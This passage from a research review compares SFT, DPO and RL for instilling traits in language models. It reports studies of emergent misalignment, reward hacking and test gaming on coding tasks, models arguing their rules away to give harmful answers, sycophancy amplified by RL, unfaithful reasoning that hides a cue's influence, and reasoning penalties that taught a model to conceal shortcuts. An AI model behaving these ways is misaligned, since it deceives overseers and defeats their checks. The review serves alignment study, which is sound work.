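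The researchers also changed RL training while keeping the users' requests the same. Anthropic's existing RL conversations about harmful requests had little or no system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's message). They added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. The model then improved faster on the bait tests, although no training conversation required it to act as an agent. The gain was small but significant.

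### Do the reasons matter?

Developers can also teach reasons through documents, which are neither demonstrations of the assistant's replies nor feedback on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why the assistant prefers some cheeses to others. One copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other's gave loyalty to America. Both copies then went through SFT on the same demonstrations, conversations in which the assistant expresses these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable items in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

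The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, just as a thousand honest answers can be consistent with both a strict rule against falsehood and a lenient one. The documents determined which value the model learned from the conversations. Training on documents and then demonstrations also worked on a more serious problem, cutting Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in tests of agents that may be replaced. Demonstrations with written reasoning but without the documents cut it only to 48%.

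Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons for rules. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One version of the constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from support for America. Which version they used made little difference to the results on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability.

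These results don't necessarily conflict. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is only remotely connected to a case such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. In Kutasov and colleagues' data, the reasons concerned the case at hand and appeared in the response itself. Li and colleagues also found that a longer list of specific rules improved behaviour, as explanations did, so explanations may help partly by adding detail. But explanations were better than extra rules at stopping Qwen2.5-32B from reinterpreting its rules to excuse harmful actions, which it did in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations.

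Khursheed and colleagues tested their models after each stage of training, which allows a rough comparison of documents, SFT and RL. The RL reward came from a judge that checked every answer against the constitution. By the end of RL, the models almost always chose the cheeses and the American companies that the constitution favoured, and they gamed simple evaluations less often than the original model. Lying on factual questions fell after the documents and SFT but returned almost to its original rate after RL, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge checked. In a test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three models ended up somewhat worse than the original. The stages used different data and always came in the same order, so RL itself may not have caused the lying to return. But the result shows that rewarding a rule in one set of conversations does not always produce the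 trait in another.

### Comparing the methods directly

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work to a writer who hopes for praise. For 49 of these, they trained four base models with both DPO and SFT, then presented the models with situations in which two values conflicted. If a model sided with a value in a share $a$ of the conflicts before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect of training was

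$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 40% to 60% gives 0.33, because it closes a third of the remaining gap. A fall from 40% to 30% gives −0.25.

Both methods worked, with an average effect on the trained value of between 0.26 and 0.42 for all eight combinations of model and method. Training also changed values that it hadn't targeted. For Qwen3-8B with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others, counting rises and falls alike. The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would change the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45.

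The pattern of these side effects depended more on the training method than on the model. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the patterns of two different models trained with the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO and SFT, even for the same model. This looks like evidence that the training signal shapes how a value generalises.

However, the two methods also used different data. For DPO, Liu and colleagues selected 4,000 pairs per value from public preference datasets and started from a model already trained with SFT on neutral examples. For SFT, they started from the base model and used 5,000 new responses that Qwen3.6-27B had written with the value as its highest priority. For each value, all four models therefore trained on the same pairs under DPO and the same responses under SFT, which could by itself explain the high correlations within each method.

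*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows the importance of the pairs by tracking the opinions that models expressed on topics such as immigration. SFT usually set these opinions early in training. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Later preference training on a standard dataset generally changed opinions less, though preference training with SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 27 points.

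Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions, so training on these comparisons does little to change the model's values. When they built pairs with clearly different opinions, preference training did change the model's values, though the outcome depended on the algorithm. The small effect of the standard datasets is therefore not evidence that comparisons can't teach values.

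*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used DPO and then SFT to give three small models eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. In the DPO stage, a teacher model with the character's constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred responses, and the student wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. After DPO, the student generated the SFT data by writing 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a biography of itself, and holding 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.

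To test the result, Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question out of character, then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier tried to identify the intended character from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both DPO and SFT. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. A judge also found the responses more coherent after SFT in 75 to 88% of comparisons.

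SFT clearly added something, but this doesn't show that examples are better than comparisons. SFT came after DPO and added more training and new content, and the model that wrote the SFT examples had learned the character through DPO. The DPO stage wasn't purely comparative, because its loss included a small term for imitating the preferred responses. Most of the characters also differ in manner, such as sarcasm, which is much easier to recognise in a reply than honesty. Maiya and colleagues suggest replacing DPO with RL in future work.

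### A whole character from one number

Since a reward carries far less information than a demonstration, we might expect examples to convey a character and rewards to teach only narrow habits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tested this with bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had found that SFT on insecure code can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After SFT on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

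When a model told to give bad advice writes the demonstrations, they might pass on its whole manner. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with RL. They gave it no examples, and a grader gave higher rewards for inaccurate answers in the same kinds of fields. The model still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another character that was not ChatGPT.

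Wang and colleagues suggest that such a character is easy to specify because the model already contains it from pretraining. They found a direction of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this activity made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. If the model does already contain the character, training only has to select it, which takes little information.

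Examples can select a character too, so broad generalisation is not unique to RL. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), SFT on a sycophantic character's answers in one field made the model agree excessively in other fields. OpenAI's experiment with health conversations was similar, but it used RL and a good trait. Good examples can also have broad effects. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 200 examples of correct health advice, which removed nearly all of its malicious answers to unrelated questions.

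Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, but under SFT, safety training made no clear difference to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training responses. The two methods were tested on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the experiments in which RL couldn't reinforce a solution that never occurred. By the same reasoning, RL should strengthen honesty more quickly in a model that is already honest half the time than in one that almost always flatters.

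### Signal, content and a missing experiment

The largest effects in these studies came from changing the training content while keeping the method fixed. In RL, a different reward removed the gains from trait training. In SFT, rewriting the advice reduced bad behaviour from 19% to about 1%, and documents about cheese changed what models learned from identical demonstrations. None of these studies changed only the method while keeping the content fixed, so the effect of the method itself on traits remains largely unmeasured. The best candidate for such an effect is that RL depends more on the starting model. Another is that DPO tends to pick up every consistent difference between two sources, such as the larger Qwen model's tendency to give in to users.

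A matched experiment could use OpenAI's conversations about health, with their criteria, and test the models outside health. Every version would start from the same model and use the same prompts, the same judge and the same number of updates. They would differ as follows:

| Training | Author of the responses | Use of the worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on rewrites | A stronger model, correcting drafts to meet the criteria | None |
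| SFT on the model's own best responses | The model in training, with fresh samples each round | Discarded |
| DPO | The model in training | Rejected response in each pair |
| RL | The model in training | Negative weight |
| SFT on saved responses | The model during the RL run, best responses only | Discarded |

Comparing RL with SFT on the model's own best responses would show what the penalties add. Comparing SFT on fresh responses with SFT on rewritten ones would show whether it matters who writes the examples. SFT on responses saved from RL would test whether training on that text is enough to get RL's benefits, as it largely was in Hou and colleagues' experiments on reasoning. A further run could use each draft and its rewrite as a DPO pair, to see whether the model learns anything from the draft that it can't learn from the rewrite alone.

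The researchers would also have to vary the content to tell whether it matters more than the method. They could use each method twice, once with criteria that cover only the action and once with criteria that also cover the reasons. Comparing models with equal scores on new health conversations would keep a method from appearing better merely because it trained the model harder. A different judge should grade the final tests. The researchers should also count refusals separately, because a model that declines every difficult request can look both honest and harmless.

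The earlier results on reasoning suggest that good demonstrations, written in the model's own style and covering varied situations, would come close to RL, but for traits this is a guess. If RL clearly outperformed SFT on responses saved from the RL run, the reward would be adding something that examples can't. If changing the criteria affected the scores more than changing the method, a developer with limited time should spend it on the criteria.

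## Do trained traits last, and what does a faulty reward do to them?

A model that is honest at the end of character training may not stay honest. Users can tell it to play a dishonest character, customers can fine-tune it on their own data, and its developer may train it further with RL for programming or other work. Researchers have tested traits against all three, and so far whether a trait lasts depends mostly on whether the new pressure rewards its opposite.

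### Hostile prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues placed a description of a character before each conversation. One described a bad medical adviser who misjudges urgency, sounds too confident and leaves out important facts. Another called for mental-health replies that the model is not supposed to give, and a third described a careful medical adviser. The table shows average scores on five evaluations of health and mental health, where higher is better.

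| Character in the prompt | After standard RL | After RL with trait conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad adviser's description lowered the score by 0.251 after standard RL but by only 0.119 after trait training. The careful adviser's description raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model was still influenced by such prompts. Refusals may explain some of its resistance, since this model refused more often in general and refusing to play a reckless doctor probably scores better than playing one.

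A trait can also depend on the name a prompt gives the model. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an agent, would sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. They suggest that the model had partly stopped acting as the character shaped by safety training and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories.

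Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined in *PerMix-RLVR* whether RL with checkable answers makes models less sensitive to assigned characters in general. They gave models mathematics problems along with one of 16 characters, such as an expert or a carpenter, and divided the accuracy under the worst character by the accuracy under the best. A score of 1 means that the character made no difference. Among released models, the Qwen3 family was more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which they link to Qwen3's use of this kind of RL. But the families differ in many other ways, and only the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison was trained with this kind of RL directly, while the smaller ones learned from larger models' outputs.

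Their controlled experiment produced different results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics using several methods, then tested it on harder problems and on a role-playing benchmark that measures how well a model stays in character.

| Training | Accuracy, worst character (%) | Accuracy, best character (%) | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
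| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 30.3 | 37.2 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions | 37.6 | 48.2 | 0.764 | 3.12 |
| RL | 34.0 | 49.6 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RL with characters in the training prompts | 41.0 | 48.6 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RL made the model only slightly more stable, less so than either kind of SFT in the table. SFT on the dataset's solutions improved stability mainly by lowering accuracy under the best character, and it weakened role-play much more than RL, which weakened it a little. The best results came from varying the characters during RL, much as varying the stated rules had helped SFT in Lin and colleagues' puzzles. This experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that RL by itself protects a model from the characters in its prompts. It also tested only accuracy in mathematics, and a persona such as a carpenter doesn't push a model to be dishonest.

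### Harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it could remove a trait that a prompt only suppresses. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had been through RL with trait conversations, and the other had not yet been through any RL. Their scores changed as follows:

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Trait-trained model |
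|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice. Trait training reduced the damage by an average of only 0.07 on the two health evaluations, compared with 0.26 on the other three. The trait-trained model still learned most of the bad behavior in medicine, but the behavior spread to other subjects much less than in the other model.

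As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison can't show that the trait conversations were responsible. In their other experiments, they compared the trait-trained model with one that had received the same amount of standard RL. Here the comparison model had received none, so any long RL run might have made the trait-trained model's behaviour harder to change.

Models that learn about good AI behaviour from documents before fine-tuning can lose the benefit if a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples conflict with what they learned, according to work by Baines and colleagues (2026) cited by Khursheed and colleagues.

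### Later RL with an unrelated goal

After character training, a developer may run more RL to improve a model's programming or mathematics. Oh and colleagues derive a formula that helps to predict what this does to a trait. They imagine that the model first picks a style $s$ and then works on problem $x$ in that style, with a chance $\mu(s,x)$ of reaching the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy uses each style with probability

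$$\pi_\star(s \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

The reward doesn't depend directly on style, but training on it makes the styles that succeed more often more common. The same calculation applies to honesty if we treat honest work and cheating as two styles. Suppose a model works honestly on 90% of programming tasks and passes the tests 20% of the time, and cheats on the other 10% and passes 90% of the time. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 100, RL raises the share of cheating from 10% to about 32%. If the resulting model then trains on harder tasks, where honest work again passes 20% of the time and cheating 90%, the share rises to about 68%. If cheating and honest work passed equally often, the shares would not change.

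According to this formula, a trait should survive any RL whose reward it doesn't affect. Kutasov and colleagues studied a more favourable case, in which RL rewarded behaviour in line with the trait. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three first learned from documents about Anthropic's constitution, and then one received general SFT, one SFT on harmless behaviour, and one SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL aimed at harmlessness. The advantages from the documents and the SFT persisted, and the models continued to improve during RL. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training encourages it.

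Khursheed and colleagues cite mixed results on whether trained traits last through RL with other goals. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further RL for ability. In work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, some of the benefits of alignment documents disappeared during later training for ability.

Khursheed and colleagues' own models show that a trait can fade even when nothing rewards its opposite. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later RL, but the preference for America often weakened, even when part of the reward still supported it. The formula can't explain this because it treats each problem separately. In a real model, tasks share parameters, so an update for one task can disturb behaviour in another.

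### Later RL that rewards the opposite

The hardest test of trained traits is to reward a model for breaking its own rules. Khursheed and colleagues did this with their character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b. In one experiment, the new reward favoured answering harmful requests worded in a particular style and refusing other harmful requests.

Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests in that style. After 60 steps, it did so for 82%. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original model after 120. When the researchers rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts in the same run, the character-trained models still reached 65%. Reminding them of the constitution afterwards didn't bring the rate close to its earlier level.

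Character training slowed the change about as much without the rule against causing harm, so that rule doesn't explain the delay. The character-trained models gave fewer harmful answers at the start, so RL may simply have had fewer to reinforce.

The models also differed in how they reasoned before a harmful answer. In 92% of these cases, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because the harm was too minor to count. The original model did so in 34% of cases and often gave no justification. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character-trained models still remembered their rules but had learned to interpret them narrowly.

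The reward plausibly explains this. SFT had trained the models to consider the constitution in their reasoning, while the new reward scored only the answer. If a model considers a rule against harm and then has to give a harmful answer to earn the reward, RL reinforces whatever argument connects the two. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents explaining the reasons for rules had made such reinterpretation rarer. Here, models whose constitution gave reasons argued their rules away about as often as the others, so explanations that help against temptation may not help against a reward for harmful answers.

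A second experiment used programming tasks that the model could pass by gaming the tests. On one benchmark of impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure, did not reduce cheating. The models had learned to follow the rule in conversation but did not apply it to code.

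Some of the character did survive in other settings. After RL that rewarded cheating in code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule. After the RL on harmful requests, the original model lied more often on factual questions, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before. But the same RL made every model take harmful actions more often in tests of agents.

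These experiments used one model with 20 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, and only one character-training run for each version of the constitution. The faulty rewards were extreme: half of the prompts in the first experiment used the special style, and every programming task in the second could be gamed. If a developer's mistake affected only a few tasks, or somebody noticed it early, a delay like the one at 60 steps would be more valuable than it was here.

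### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

Developers don't usually reward cheating on purpose. But models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check, according to Gray Swan, an AI security company whose benchmark is covered in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while models from several other developers exceeded 10%.

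A reward can also have errors that are too small to notice at first but matter more the harder the policy optimises the reward. Suppose a reward model overrates responses with a particular habit by half a point. RL with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of any response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so this error multiplies the odds of responses with the habit by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.05$, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model, it is about 22,000.

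Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show this in two tasks that have no answer key. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and to write short stories, using one based on readers' preferences. The reward models' scores kept rising through 200 steps of RL, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell.

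| Training | Counselling, best score | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best score | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The responses also became repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a fault in a single response, which may be why the reward models missed them. A judge comparing two replies to one patient can't tell that the model opens most of its other replies the same way.

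Baldo and colleagues' remedy was to add penalties as the habits appeared. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty to a list. Another model checked every new response against the list, and each match cost half a point:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model trained this way ended with a lower score from the reward model but did better on the benchmarks.

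The penalties worked only on habits that a person or model had identified. "Okay" spread just as quickly under this method until a penalty targeted it. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Penalties can therefore repair a comparative reward during training, but new ones are needed as the policy learns to exploit new weaknesses in that reward.

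### How a slight preference becomes constant flattery

Judges who slightly prefer flattery cause the same problem. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an honest or a flattering review of a dull poem, and 55% of judges prefer the flattering one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flattering review's reward is higher by $\log(55/45)$, or about 0.2. RL with $\beta = 0.05$ then makes the flattering review about 55 times as likely as the honest one, so the model flatters 98% of the time. Even a reward model that reproduced the judges' preferences perfectly would give this result, so more comparisons from the same judges would not help.

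Imitating writers of whom 55% flatter would leave the rate at 55%, whereas RL turns that small majority into a near certainty.

A faulty reward can also affect the reasons a model gives. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a Scale AI experiment in which some prompts contained a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with the cue, even when the cue was wrong. The model learned to choose A and argue that A was correct, without mentioning the professor's influence. The reward reinforced a justification along with the answer, as it did in the character-trained models that argued they need not follow their rules.

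The researchers responded by using SFT to teach models to acknowledge when a cue was influencing them. Models trained this way almost always did so, while ordinary models usually did not. The training made the fault visible in the response, where a developer could find it, but didn't stop the models from following the cue.

### A penalty on the mention

Penalising a model for admitting a fault can teach it to hide the fault. Suppose that passing a task's check earns 1 point, a shortcut always passes, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and the model loses 0.8 points if its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 points on average, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.2, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than a mentioned shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores highest, however large the penalty is.

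*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run's results appear in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

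In a similar run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, which the reward for passing the check could explain by itself. The other run was small and not part of any released model, and at its end the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

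The penalty lowered the probability of the words it could detect, just as penalising "wonderful" in the poem example made "delightful" more likely. To reduce the shortcuts themselves, the developer has to base the penalty on the solution or fix the check so that shortcuts no longer pass.

### Errors in demonstrations

Flawed demonstrations can also do serious damage, as when SFT on insecure code led to emergent misalignment. But that flaw is in the data before training starts, so a developer can look for it. No one could have found the "galactic" stories by reading Baldo and colleagues' comparisons, because the policy developed that habit only during RL. Inspecting demonstrations can still miss flaws, since a model's general habits may not be obvious in any one response.

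The two kinds of error also respond differently to longer training. A model trained to imitate examples gains nothing by exceeding their error rate, whereas a policy that exploits a fault in its reward can keep raising its score by doing so. Stopping early therefore helps with over-optimisation. In Baldo and colleagues' runs, however, the best checkpoint without penalties was still worse than the final checkpoint with them, so stopping early also gave up improvements that a better reward could have produced.

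Errors caused by a faulty reward can carry over into later demonstrations. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) discusses incidents at Anthropic like the one at Google. It warns that developers may use an affected model's reasoning as examples for a later model, which could then inherit part of the habit of leaving things out. The later model's own reward might not have the fault, so its developers would have to look for the cause in the examples.
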